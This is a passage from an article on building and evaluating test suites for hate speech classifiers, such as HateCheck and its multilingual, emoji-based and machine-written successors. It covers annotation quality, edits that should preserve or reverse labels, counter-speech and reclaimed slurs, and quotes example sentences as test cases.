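SEAHateCheck's text gives an average gold quality rate of 0.83 for its four languages, which matches its count of 13,579 accepted cases out of 16,415. The rates in its tables average 0.89, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The figures above come from the tables because they list each language separately. Either average is well above the 0.72 for silver cases. For the last four languages, the gold rate is the share of cases on which all annotators agreed, because SGHateCheck didn't ask annotators about naturalness or context.

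Function match is the more serious problem. In Malay and Singlish, annotators found the intended behaviour in a silver case less than half the time, and even in Thai they did not find it in three judgements out of ten. Most of these cases were still about the right group and had the right label. A language model given several examples can easily copy their subject and hostility, but the behaviour often depends on a detail of form, such as a negation or a pronoun that refers back to an earlier sentence.

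An off-target case can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. For example, if 40% of the cases in a test of negated hate were friendly statements with no negation, a classifier that recognised friendly statements but got every real negation wrong would score 40%. The tester would conclude that it sometimes understands negation.

The silver quality rate should reflect this problem but doesn't. According to Ng and colleagues, a silver case had to match its behaviour to count as high quality. The Singlish figures are inconsistent with that rule. With a function-match score of 0.44, at most 66% of the cases could have won two of three votes, yet the quality rate is 86%. The published rate must therefore have been calculated without function match or with a looser rule.

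In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) tried to solve the problem with an automatic filter. They asked GPT-3.5 for 40 messages per group for each of HateCheck's behaviours except altered spellings, then passed the messages through a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another. For negated hate, the filter first tested whether "That text contains a negation" followed from the message. If it did, a program deleted the negating words, and the model tested whether the remaining text contained hate speech against the group. Only messages that passed both tests stayed in the suite.

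The filter rejected "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered" because the message, though harmless and about the right group, contained no negation. It also removed a compliment to LGBTQ+ people that GPT-3.5 had generated as a neutral statement. In total, it reduced the set from 5,874 messages to 4,731.

Human judges found that filtering improved the messages but left some errors. Jin and colleagues had crowd workers assess the messages about trans people and those about no protected group. The workers' labels matched the intended ones for 92.7% of the filtered messages. One trained expert judged that 88.6% showed the intended behaviour, up from 83.3% before filtering. Filtering raised this share by about five percentage points in the sample, but it discarded about a fifth of the suite's messages.

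Some of the remaining errors are obvious. The first example kept for harmless words that resemble slurs is a wish for someone to have a "transparent" day, and the first example of a reclaimed slur contains no slur. A call to eradicate heterosexuals is labelled non-hateful, as abuse of an unprotected group. That label is wrong because HateCheck's definition protects people on the basis of sexual orientation.

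### Control against realism

Despite these faults, machine-written cases can cover hate that templates miss. Templates such as "[IDENTITY] are stupid" can't express accusations that vary by group, such as the accusation that immigrants are criminals. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that SGHateCheck's fixed templates miss some forms of hate, including ways of demeaning a trans person. GPT-3.5 produced claims that appeared neither in its instructions nor in HateCheck, for example that trans people are "against the natural order". The classifier HateBERT also did worse on GPT-3.5's messages than on HateCheck's cases for ten of thirteen hateful behaviours.

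Jin and colleagues measured variety with self-BLEU, which scores how much each text's word sequences overlap with those of the other texts. Over sequences of up to four words, HateCheck scored 0.76 and the machine-written GPT-HateCheck scored 0.59, so GPT-HateCheck is less repetitive. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. GPT-HateCheck scored 22 and HateCheck 67. The perplexity comparison is less convincing, because text written by one language model may well be predictable to another whether or not people write that way.

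The extra variety means less control. In a machine-written suite, each group has its own sentences, so a lower score for one group may only mean that its sentences were harder. Filtering also leaves the groups unequal in size, and GPT-HateCheck ended up with 606 messages about women and 741 about black people. A template suite is better for comparing groups or isolating one behaviour. Machine-written cases are more useful for finding phrasings that the template writers didn't think of, if someone has checked the cases.

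### What to check before using a machine-written suite

Annotators should check the label and the behaviour separately, because people who agree on one may not agree on the other. The crowd workers who assessed GPT-HateCheck reached a kappa of 0.63 on whether a message was hateful, but only 0.05 on whether it showed the intended behaviour. All three gave the same answer about behaviour for 49% of the messages. Three people who each said yes at random 77% of the time would all agree on about 47%. Jin and colleagues suspected that the workers had rushed through the instructions, so they turned to the expert. But the expert was a single doctoral student, so their best estimate of how often messages showed the intended behaviour depends on one person's judgement.

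For some behaviours, a simple program can do part of the checking, such as confirming that a message contains a negation or has two sentences. A trained reader still has to judge whether a pronoun refers to the right group or whether a quotation is there to condemn hate.

Control cases show whether annotators can judge if a case matches a given behaviour. Ng and colleagues mixed in 15 cases that matched the behaviour shown to annotators and 15 that belonged to a different one. On these controls, alpha for function match was above 0.8 in SEAHateCheck's four languages but only 0.29 in Tamil. The Tamil score of 0.67 in the table therefore means little, even though it is one of the highest.

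The sample must also include enough cases for each behaviour. A hundred cases spread over 22 behaviours gives four or five for each, which is enough to estimate a rough average but not to identify which tests fail to test the intended behaviour. The sample should also cover every group. Jin and colleagues refined their instructions using messages about black people, then had annotators judge only messages about trans people or no protected group, so the quality of the messages about other groups is unknown.

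Naturalness and dependence on context are worth checking, but their agreement scores are easy to misread. Annotators found 99% of the Vietnamese gold cases natural, yet alpha for that question was only 0.07. When almost every answer is the same, chance agreement is about 98%, so a few isolated flags can bring alpha close to zero. The low alpha does mean that annotators rarely flagged the same sentence, so a single flag is weak evidence that a case is unnatural.

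A tester should also look for missing cases. Language models refuse some requests for hateful text, and Ng and colleagues chose SEA-LION partly because it refused less often than the alternative. They warn that refusals may still have skewed the set. If the refusals mostly concern the most severe hate, the suite will contain too little of it, and testers can't detect this by checking the finished cases.

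Filtering doesn't help when nearly every test case a model generates for a behaviour is wrong. This happened when GPT-3.5 wrote cases for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that resemble slurs, both of which depend on a word having a second meaning. Jin and colleagues concluded that people may have to write such cases by hand, as in HateCheck.

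## Edits that should leave the label unchanged

Once annotators have confirmed a set of cases, a tester can edit the texts and see whether the classifier's answers change. A label-preserving edit is one that should leave the correct label unchanged, such as a typing error or a switch from a statement to a rhetorical question. "I haet immigrants" is as hateful as "I hate immigrants", so a classifier that flags only the correctly spelled version has made a mistake.

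### Pass conditions for labels and scores

The simplest pass condition is that the classifier gives both texts the same label. The invariance failure rate is the share of pairs that break it:

invariance failure rate = pairs whose two labels differ ÷ all pairs

A label can flip after a small change in the classifier's score or stay the same after a large one. Suppose the threshold is 0.50. If an edit lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.49, the pair fails even though the score barely changed. If another edit lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.55, the pair passes, but the classifier would miss the edited text if the platform later raised its threshold to 0.60.

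A tester who can see the scores can require them to stay within a tolerance, for example |original score − edited score| ≤ 0.1. Under this rule, the first pair passes and the second fails. CheckList counts a failure only if the label changes and the score also changes by more than the tolerance, so both pairs would pass.

Language models' answers are often partly random, so a label may change even when the text doesn't. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Flan-T5 gave the same answer in all three runs for only 70% to 77% of HateCheck cases, depending on the definition in its instructions. Mistral did so for 96% to 97%. Testers should therefore run the unedited texts several times first to see how often the label changes without any edit. Alternatively, they can remove most of the randomness by setting the model's temperature to 0, as Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) did with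 ChatGPT in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*.

### Checking that the label survived the edit

Some edits change the meaning by accident. "Immigrants belong nowhere" is hateful, but adding a space turns it into "Immigrants belong now here", which is friendly. An automatic test would record a failure if a classifier correctly changed its answer from hateful to harmless. Deleting letters at random can also produce an unreadable sentence, for which "hateful" is no longer a defensible gold label.

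Rephrasing can also change the label. "Why are immigrants so useless?" is still hateful because it takes the insult for granted, but "Are immigrants useless?" could come from someone about to argue that they aren't. HateCheck's published example, "Why is it that all [IDENTITY] are repulsive?", also takes the insult for granted.

Annotators therefore need to label the edited text itself, preferably without seeing the original, because reading the original first makes the edited version easier to understand. Röttger and colleagues trained annotators for HateCheck, who judged its altered spellings along with the other cases. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three annotators label all 3,930 cases of HatemojiCheck, a suite for hate expressed with emoji. The annotators disagreed about 289 cases or flagged them as unrealistic. The researchers then interviewed the annotators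 to separate their mistakes from faulty cases, and replaced 119 cases.

### Failures that the edit did not cause

Missing an edited text shows sensitivity to the edit only if the classifier caught the original. The more informative figure is a conditional failure rate:

conditional failure rate = pairs with a correct original and a wrong edited version ÷ pairs with a correct original

Suppose a classifier catches 60 of 100 hateful sentences. After a spelling edit, it catches 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. It misses 46% of the edited sentences, but the edit caused only 6 of those misses, or 10% of the 60 sentences the classifier originally caught.

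Published results usually give separate averages for plain and edited cases, which only set limits on the conditional rate. In *A Modular Taxonomy*, Mistral missed 33% of HateCheck cases with added spaces and 25% of plain expressions of strong dislike. In 100 pairs with those error rates, if Mistral missed the same 25 sentences both times, the edit would have caused 8 new failures among the 75 correct originals, or 11%. If it caught all 25 once they were edited, the edit would have caused 33 new failures, or 44%. The true rate is probably closer to 11%, since errors within a pair tend to occur together, but confirming this would require pair-by-pair results.

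### Altered spellings

HateCheck has five spelling tests: swapped adjacent characters, missing characters, missing word boundaries, added spaces between characters, and leet speak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. In the original experiments, Perspective detected 95.7% to 98.6% of plain explicit derogation but only 68.2% to 88.7% of cases with altered spellings. It missed few plain cases, so the altered spellings probably caused most of the additional errors. Two BERT models, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, did far worse.

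The table adds the English results for ChatGPT from Das and colleagues, and figures from *A Modular Taxonomy* for two small open models, which are averaged over many wordings of the definition. Each number is the percentage of hateful cases the classifier caught.

| HateCheck test | Two BERT models, 2021 | Perspective, tested in 2020 | ChatGPT, 2023 | Llama-3, 2025 | Mistral, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
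| Plain: strong negative emotion | 88.6–90.7 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 74.6 |
| Plain: very negative attributes | 84.3–88.6 | 95.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 77.9 |
| Plain: dehumanisation | 80.7–91.4 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Swapped adjacent characters | 58.6–69.9 | 88.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 77.6 |
| Missing characters | 47.9–59.3 | 74.3 | 100 | 94.5 | 76.0 |
| Missing word boundaries | 51.1–68.1 | 80.1 | 99.3 | 96.6 | 70.4 |
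| Added spaces between characters | 37.6–43.9 | 74.0 | 100 | 92.2 | 67.0 |
| Leet speak | 43.9–48.0 | 68.2 | 100 | 94.1 | 73.0 |

ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, had almost no trouble with these English spellings. Llama-3 also did well, but this may partly reflect a tendency to flag anything that resembles hate, since it wrongly flagged 94% of the counter-speech that quotes hate. Mistral's weak results are weaker evidence of trouble with spelling than they seem, because it caught no more than 78% of the cases in two of the three plain tests.

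A classifier can do better on edited cases than on plain ones. SiftNinja caught 22.5% of HateCheck's cases with added spaces but at most 10% in any of the plain derogation tests. For Multilingual HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues took XLM-T, a model already trained on 198 million Twitter posts in over 30 languages, and fine-tuned it on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. In Portuguese it caught 83% to 95% of cases with altered spellings, about the same as the 84% to 91% it caught in plain derogation. The earlier training may have helped, because Twitter posts contain many misspellings.

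ChatGPT's results were nearly perfect in English, but it caught only 83.5% of Polish cases with missing word boundaries and 86.4% of Hindi cases with missing characters. In some of these cases it gave no label.

### Variation in Arabic, Mandarin and Singlish

Most of the English spelling tests don't suit Arabic or Chinese script. For Arabic, Multilingual HateCheck keeps the test of added spaces and introduces tests of Latin character replacement, repeated characters, accepted alternative spellings, and Arabizi, the chat alphabet for writing Arabic in Latin characters. For Mandarin, it tests homophone character replacement, character decomposition, and Pinyin, the romanised spelling. Several of these are ordinary ways of writing, so a classifier that fails these tests may leave groups of users less protected.

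XLM-T, which had no Arabic or Mandarin hate speech in its fine-tuning data, caught 61% of the Arabizi cases, compared with 83% to 93% of plain Arabic derogation. Pinyin reduced detection less. XLM-T caught 76.5% of those cases, about the same as its worst result on plain Mandarin derogation.

ChatGPT caught 75.9% of the Arabizi cases in 2023, but it gave no label for another 20.3%, so it labelled only about 4% harmless. A tester should report refusals separately, because a platform can send an unlabelled post to a human reviewer. On the three Mandarin tests, ChatGPT caught between 94% and 97%.

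In SGHateCheck, Ng and colleagues used spelling tests for Singlish and the script-specific tests for Mandarin. They left spelling variation out of the Malay and Tamil suites to simplify translation, so overall scores in those two languages don't measure how well a classifier detects misspelled hate speech.

In SEAHateCheck (2026), Ng and colleagues found that character-level edits still lowered the scores of several language models. After they fine-tuned nine open models on social media posts, seven had a lower overall F1 in Mandarin, with Gemma's falling from 77 to 65. They suggest that the training posts contained too few spellings of the kind the suite tests. That is plausible, but the drop alone can't confirm it, because the overall F1 covers every behaviour in the suite.

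### Questions, opinions and pronouns

HateCheck has two tests of phrasing, for questions and opinions, and two tests of reference. In the reference tests, a pronoun links the group to the abuse, as in "I have met many [IDENTITY] and I hate every single one of them." The pronoun and the group's name may be in different clauses or different sentences.

Older classifiers handled these edits better than altered spellings. Perspective caught 98.5% to 100% of the cases in the four tests, and the weaker BERT model caught 71% to 81%. ChatGPT caught all of them in English in 2023. In the 2026 results, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini caught at least 98% on all four tests in both Mandarin and Singlish.

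Other models did worse, but not always because of the phrasing. DeepSeek caught only 69% of the Mandarin cases in which the reference crosses a sentence boundary, but it also caught only 73% to 86% of plain Mandarin derogation, so difficulty with pronouns may not explain the low score. The evidence that phrasing matters is stronger for the open model Qwen, which caught 30% of hateful questions in Tagalog, compared with 72% of hateful opinions and 57% to 89% of plain derogation. Qwen caught 93% of the questions in Mandarin and Singlish, so the weakness doesn't extend to every language. These comparisons are rough because the phrasing tests and the plain tests use different sentences.

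### Emoji in place of words

HatemojiCheck allows closer comparisons because it has matched versions without emoji. Kirk and colleagues chose its seven tests after reviewing earlier research and analysing 3,295 tweets:

- Verb Swap replaces a threatening verb with an emoji.
- Identity Swap replaces a group's name with an emoji for the same group, so it is not an identity swap in the sense of substituting another group.
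- Descriptor Swap replaces an insulting noun or an expression of disgust.
- Double Swap combines two of these replacements.
- Append adds a negative emoji to a neutral statement.
- Positive Confounder adds a cheerful emoji to a hateful statement.
- Emoji Leetspeak replaces characters or parts of words.

The suite has 2,126 of these emoji cases and 588 versions that replace the emoji with words or leave it out. Kirk and colleagues define the emoji difference as accuracy on the emoji cases minus accuracy on the versions without emoji. Perspective's was −0.16 overall, but the gap was much larger for Identity Swap, where it caught 98% of the cases that named the group in words and only 14% of those that used an emoji. It also missed every Double Swap case.

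In the Append test, removing the emoji reverses the label. "My new manager is a woman" is harmless, but adding a disgusted-face emoji makes it hateful. Kirk and colleagues therefore report no emoji difference for this test, but they include its cases in their overall figure. Excluding those cases increases Perspective's overall difference from about 16 to about 22 percentage points. Perspective caught 73% of the hateful Append cases, but it also wrongly flagged about 65% of the neutral sentences without emoji, so the emoji probably contributed little to its success.

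ChatGPT had a different weakness in 2023. It caught 97.5% of the Identity Swap cases but only 63.9% of the Positive Confounder cases, such as "I find all [IDENTITY] disgusting" followed by a raised-hands emoji. Without the emoji, it caught 98.9%, missing one of 88 sentences. Each sentence has five emoji versions, so the conditional failure rate (the share of emoji versions missed when the sentence was caught without emoji) must be between 35% and 37%. The cheerful emoji clearly caused these failures. Perspective caught 93% of the Positive Confounder cases with or without the emoji. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to Perspective ignoring the emoji.

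ChatGPT's Verb Swap results show why the choice of failure rate matters. ChatGPT detected 85.0% of the threats written in words and 98.3% of those with an emoji verb. Each of the 60 worded threats has five emoji versions. ChatGPT missed 9 of the worded threats, which account for 45 pairs, but only 5 of the 300 emoji versions. In at least 40 pairs, it therefore missed the original but detected the emoji version, so the invariance failure rate is at least 13%. At most 5 of the 255 pairs with a detected original failed, so the conditional failure rate is at most 2%.

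## Edits that should reverse the label

A polarity flip is a small edit that reverses the correct label. Changing one word turns "I hate immigrants", which is hateful under HateCheck's definition, into "I love immigrants", which is harmless. A classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" gives both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

Label-preserving edits can't expose this fault, because the classifier would correctly flag both versions of a hateful sentence. To expose it, the tester has to keep the suspicious word and make the text harmless. The edit should also be small, because two texts that differ in many ways give the classifier many other clues for telling them apart.

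### Contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data

Linguists have long compared minimal pairs, such as two words that differ by one sound. Two projects adapted this idea to build datasets for language software.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews, turning positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. Each revision had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or added sarcasm, and one changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Two workers revised each review. The researchers inspected the revisions, rejected about 2% and kept one for each of 2,440 reviews. They called the combined originals and revisions counterfactually augmented data, because each revision shows how the review might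 have read if the verdict had been different.

A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on 1,707 of the original reviews, correctly labelled 80% of other originals but only 51% of the revised versions, about the same as guessing. It had learned to associate "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones. The workers had left such words alone, since a film's genre doesn't determine whether the reviewer liked it. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87% to 82%. Kaushik and colleagues also wanted to train classifiers on the pairs.

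*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses similar edits only for testing. A contrast set is a group of close variants of one test item, usually with a different correct label from the original. Researchers who knew the material well wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and for most of the datasets an edit took one to three minutes. They wrote the edits without looking at any model's answers, because the sets might otherwise have reflected that model's quirks.

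BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions. It labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs, which Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency. Team members who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edits hadn't simply made the task harder.

An edit meant to reverse the label is only useful if the label changes. In 2026, Wang and Song ran four language models on Kaushik and colleagues' reviews, and all four mislabelled the same 170 texts. Almost half of these were negative reviews that workers had rewritten as positive, and the models' explanations pointed to leftover criticism or sarcasm. Some of those reviews may still have been partly negative. Edits to hateful texts carry the same risk. For example, "I don't hate immigrants, I despise them" contains a negation but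 is still hateful.

### How four classifiers did on HateCheck's flips

Röttger and colleagues were the first to build such contrasts into a test suite for hate speech. Wang and Song counted 600 linked pairs of cases with different labels in the published data. The table shows the percentage of cases that each classifier labelled correctly in the original experiments. BERT A and BERT B are the same model, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets.

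| Test | Correct label | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hateful statement | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate built from a negated positive statement | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Positive statement about a group | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Neutral statement about a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100 |
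| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Profanity without hate | Harmless | 99.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Abuse of objects | Harmless | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 100 |
| Abuse of individuals | Harmless | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100 |
| Abuse of unprotected groups, such as professions | Harmless | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
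| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless words that look like slurs | Harmless | 66.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 33.3 |

SiftNinja has the highest score in the first row, 96.2% on negated hate, because it flagged almost nothing. It flagged 5 of the 133 harmless sentences in that test and only 4 of the 140 hateful sentences in the next one. Perspective flagged almost everything, including 96.2% of the harmless sentences and 96.4% of the hateful ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different sentences, but neither system showed any sign of telling the two kinds apart. Random guessing would average 50% over both tests. Perspective averaged 50.1%, SiftNinja 49.6%, BERT A 48.9% and BERT B 36.4%.

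Perspective's accuracy also depended on how much of the hateful version the edit kept. It did worst on negated hate and counter-speech, which keep both the group's name and the hostile words. When a text kept only one of these, Perspective's accuracy ranged from 54% on positive statements about a group to 95% on abuse of objects. Label-reversing edits that keep most of the hateful text are therefore the hardest for this kind of classifier, and the ones a tester most needs.

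### Negation and changes of predicate

Negation can reverse the label in either direction. It turns the hateful "Immigrants deserve to suffer" into the harmless "No immigrant deserves to suffer", and the harmless "Disabled people deserve respect" into the hateful "Disabled people deserve no respect". To label all four correctly, a classifier has to identify which statement is negated and whether that statement was hostile or friendly. A suite needs both directions because a classifier that learned to treat "no" as a sign of harmless text would pass the first pair and fail the second.

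Changing the predicate, as from "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants", tests whether the classifier responds to the speaker's attitude toward the group. BERT A wrongly flagged 78% of positive statements and 79% of neutral ones such as "I live with two immigrants", as it would if the group's name alone triggered the flag. Perspective wrongly flagged 46% of the positive statements but only 16% of the neutral ones, so the name alone can't explain its errors. Emotional wording may have raised its score even when the emotion was friendly.

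In 2026, Ng and colleagues reported in SEAHateCheck that several language models without extra training still often misclassified negated hate. They suggest that a hateful word alone was enough for the models to label a text hateful.

### Profanity and unprotected targets

Three of the four classifiers caught 73% to 100% of hateful sentences with profanity and correctly labelled at least 98% of harmless ones as non-hateful. Röttger and colleagues concluded that these models can distinguish between different uses of some swear words. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because HateCheck's examples of harmless swearing, such as cursing about a bad day, don't mention a protected group. A classifier could pass both tests by flagging profanity only when it appears alongside a group's name. A harder test would include harmless sentences that contain both, such as "These immigrants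 are f\*cking brilliant."

Replacing the target can also flip the label. "I can't stand immigrants" is hateful under HateCheck's definition, while "I can't stand slow trains" and "I can't stand you" are not. The classifier has to identify the target of the abuse and determine whether the definition protects it. The older models did well on abuse of objects, but BERT A flagged most abuse of individuals and professions as hateful.

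Newer models' answers still differ from HateCheck's labels on some of these cases. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 0.95. If the models had made their mistakes independently within each test, all four would have been wrong on the same case about 2.7 times. This happened 26 times, and 24 of those cases were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." At most two of the shared mistakes therefore came from negation, counter-speech or slurs.

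When four models from different companies give the same "wrong" answer, the most likely explanation is that their labels reflect a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's. This may hardly matter to a platform that also bans harassment, since it would remove many of these posts anyway. But a researcher who used the models to measure hate speech would count ordinary insults as hate. In SEAHateCheck's languages, models did comparatively well on unprotected targets, both before and after fine-tuning.

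### Quoting hate in order to object

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "Immigrants are scum" uses the insult, while someone who writes "Saying 'immigrants are scum' is cruel" mentions it. To label the second sentence correctly, a classifier has to recognise that the writer attributes the insult to someone else and rejects it. Quotation marks help, but people often leave them out, as in "You have to stop calling immigrants scum."

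Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on hateful statements and on replies that experts had written to oppose them. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 11.1%. Perspective flagged 20% with its "toxicity" score and 21% with its "identity attack" score.

Those are far fewer mistakes than Perspective made on HateCheck, where it flagged more than 80% of counter-speech. One likely reason is that the experts' replies contained less openly hostile language. Many argued against a claim, for example by tracing a stereotype to its medieval origins. The longest passage a reply shared with the statement it answered averaged between three and four words. The hateful statements were also harder to recognise, and Perspective's identity-attack score missed a third of them.

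Gligorić and colleagues then checked whether confusing mention with use caused the mistakes. They asked the models separately whether each text used or mentioned harmful language, and compared the answers with the models' verdicts on hate speech and misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. This doesn't prove that one mistake causes the other, since some replies may just be harder in every respect, but a causal link would fit with another result. When the researchers explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step, it could usually tell use from mention, and wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the replies to hate speech. The share of hateful statements it caught fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%.

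Quotation marks seemed to make false flags more likely, perhaps because people quote the harshest language word for word. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of replies to hate speech that contained quotation marks and 7% of those that didn't. But the percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks, of which GPT-4 wrongly flagged two. The larger set of replies to misinformation showed a similar difference, 25% against 10%.

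The best language models do much better than older classifiers on HateCheck's own cases, though not uniformly. MiniMax, one of the four that Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 denouncements that quote hate, whereas Perspective wrongly flagged 146 of them in 2020. MiniMax's explanations show that it detected the quotations but applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's. In one case, the reason it gave was that the text repeats a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". The older classifiers may not have detected the quotations at all.

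In their detailed account, Ng and colleagues report that models for Southeast Asian languages scored lowest on the two counter-speech tests, although their abstract calls slang the hardest area. Fine-tuning on social media posts raised the counter-speech scores in several languages, but many models still did worse than random guessing. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training posts included plenty of open hate but little counter-speech, which would lead models to rely on hateful words. Fine-tuned models did much better on the machine-written "silver" cases, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for counter-speech and implicit insults, but this result is less convincing because many silver cases don't show the behaviour they are meant to test.

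Changing the definition in the instructions may not be enough to fix such mistakes. In *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) gave two small open models seven definitions drawn from platforms, laws and theory. The models usually got explicit hate right, but some errors on context-dependent texts persisted under every definition, so those errors probably come from the models' limits.

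### May a platform remove quoted hate?

HateCheck labels all counter-speech harmless, and some platforms agree in principle. Gligorić and colleagues note that TikTok's rule against retaliatory harassment exempts "non-harassing counter speech". Facebook advises publishers on how to word counter-speech so that it isn't mistaken for hate.

There are reasonable arguments for a stricter rule. A quoted insult still reaches the people it targets, whatever the person quoting it intends. A user can also repeat an insult with pleasure and add a few words of disapproval as cover. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that protecting counter-speech could let through harmful posts disguised this way. They add that people disagree about whether mentioning some slurs is ever acceptable, especially when a milder version is available.

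These arguments are strongest for slurs. A platform could reasonably require users to mask a slur even when they condemn it, and a tester working for that platform should relabel the affected cases. The arguments are much weaker for a sentence like "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." The insult is an ordinary adjective, and the speaker can hardly object to it without repeating it. Removing such replies would silence people who defend the targeted group and, if the classifier missed the original post, leave the insult unanswered.

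Whatever the platform's rule on quoting hate speech, the suite should include quotations that endorse hate. HateCheck has no separate test for them, so a classifier that let through anything in quotation marks could pass its test of quoted counter-speech. Users could then evade the classifier by putting hateful sentences in quotation marks. A better set would include "Immigrants are scum", "Saying 'immigrants are scum' is cruel" and "Saying 'immigrants are scum' is just being honest." If the platform allows quotation only for criticism, only the second sentence should be labelled non-hateful.

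### Slurs, reclaimed slurs and words that look like slurs

A slur can also be harmless if the speaker applies it to themselves or uses it affectionately within the group. "He's just a q\*eer" is hateful, while "I'm a proud q\*eer" is not. Some slurs also have a harmless second meaning. The b-word can refer to a female dog, and in British slang the short form of the f-word, a slur against gay men, can mean a cigarette. A classifier has to work out what the word means in the sentence and, if it is a slur, who is using it about whom.

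HateCheck's 81 cases of reclaimed slurs cover five words, and the classifiers' accuracy varied widely between them. BERT A correctly labelled all 15 cases with the b-word and 17 of the 19 with the n-word, but none of the 47 with the other three words. SiftNinja was correct only on the 15 cases with the b-word. Perspective mislabelled all 51 cases with the n-word or the short or long form of the f-word. The classifiers seem to have given each word more or less the same label every time, so the averages in the table, such as 28% or 40%, are a poor guide to how they would treat any particular word.

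*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) suggests that the fault lies partly in training data, because a classifier trained mainly on outsiders' uses of a slur may learn only its hostile use. Reclaimed slurs remain a problem for at least some newer models. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 13 harmless cases about black people as hateful, and 8 of them contained reclaimed slurs.

### Judging a slur without knowing the speaker

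Many real posts don't reveal whether the author belongs to the group. To examine how much this matters, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. The study used 100 posts for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word), and the annotators judged posts for a slur that their own community had reclaimed. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not.

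Annotators were generally less inclined to report a post containing the n-word or the f-word when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets. If the correct label depends on the author's identity, a text that doesn't reveal it has no single correct label.

Knowing the author's group would not settle the matter either. Even when all annotators assumed an author from within the group, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.17 to 0.20, and when they assumed an author from outside, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.25. They disagreed almost as much about whether a use was derogatory, with alpha at most 0.33. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since the annotators received no training and saw the posts without context. The sample was also small, and Chance and colleagues don't present it as representative. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a platform could get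 a reliable label by asking one member of the group.

For posts with the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to annotators' judgements about outside authors than to those about Black authors. On average, its score differed from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported by 0.14 if the author was an outsider and by 0.42 if the author was Black. It gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. For the f-word the two differences were nearly equal, and for the b-word Perspective was slightly closer to the judgements about in-group authors. It gave a high score to one post that paraphrased a rapper's lyrics.

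HateCheck largely avoids the problem by writing clues about the speaker into the text. A sentence in which someone proudly applies a slur to themselves suggests that they belong to the group. HateCheck's annotators confirmed the labels of these cases, so a classifier that flags one as hateful has made a mistake. A classifier that passes these tests may still do badly on posts without such clues, where people disagree about the label.

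A classifier could predict the author's identity. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained one model to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and combined what it learned with a second model that detects reclaimed slurs. On Italian and Spanish posts, the combination did about as well as an ordinary BERT-based classifier. The predictions may have been too unreliable to help, or the ordinary classifier may already have used the same clues in the text. A platform that used this approach would also be guessing its users' sexual orientation or gender identity, and many users would object even if the guesses were accurate.

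When a post doesn't reveal the speaker's identity, a tester can write two versions that do and label each separately. If annotators still disagree about a case, recording how they split is more honest than forcing a gold label on it.

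## Designing identity swaps

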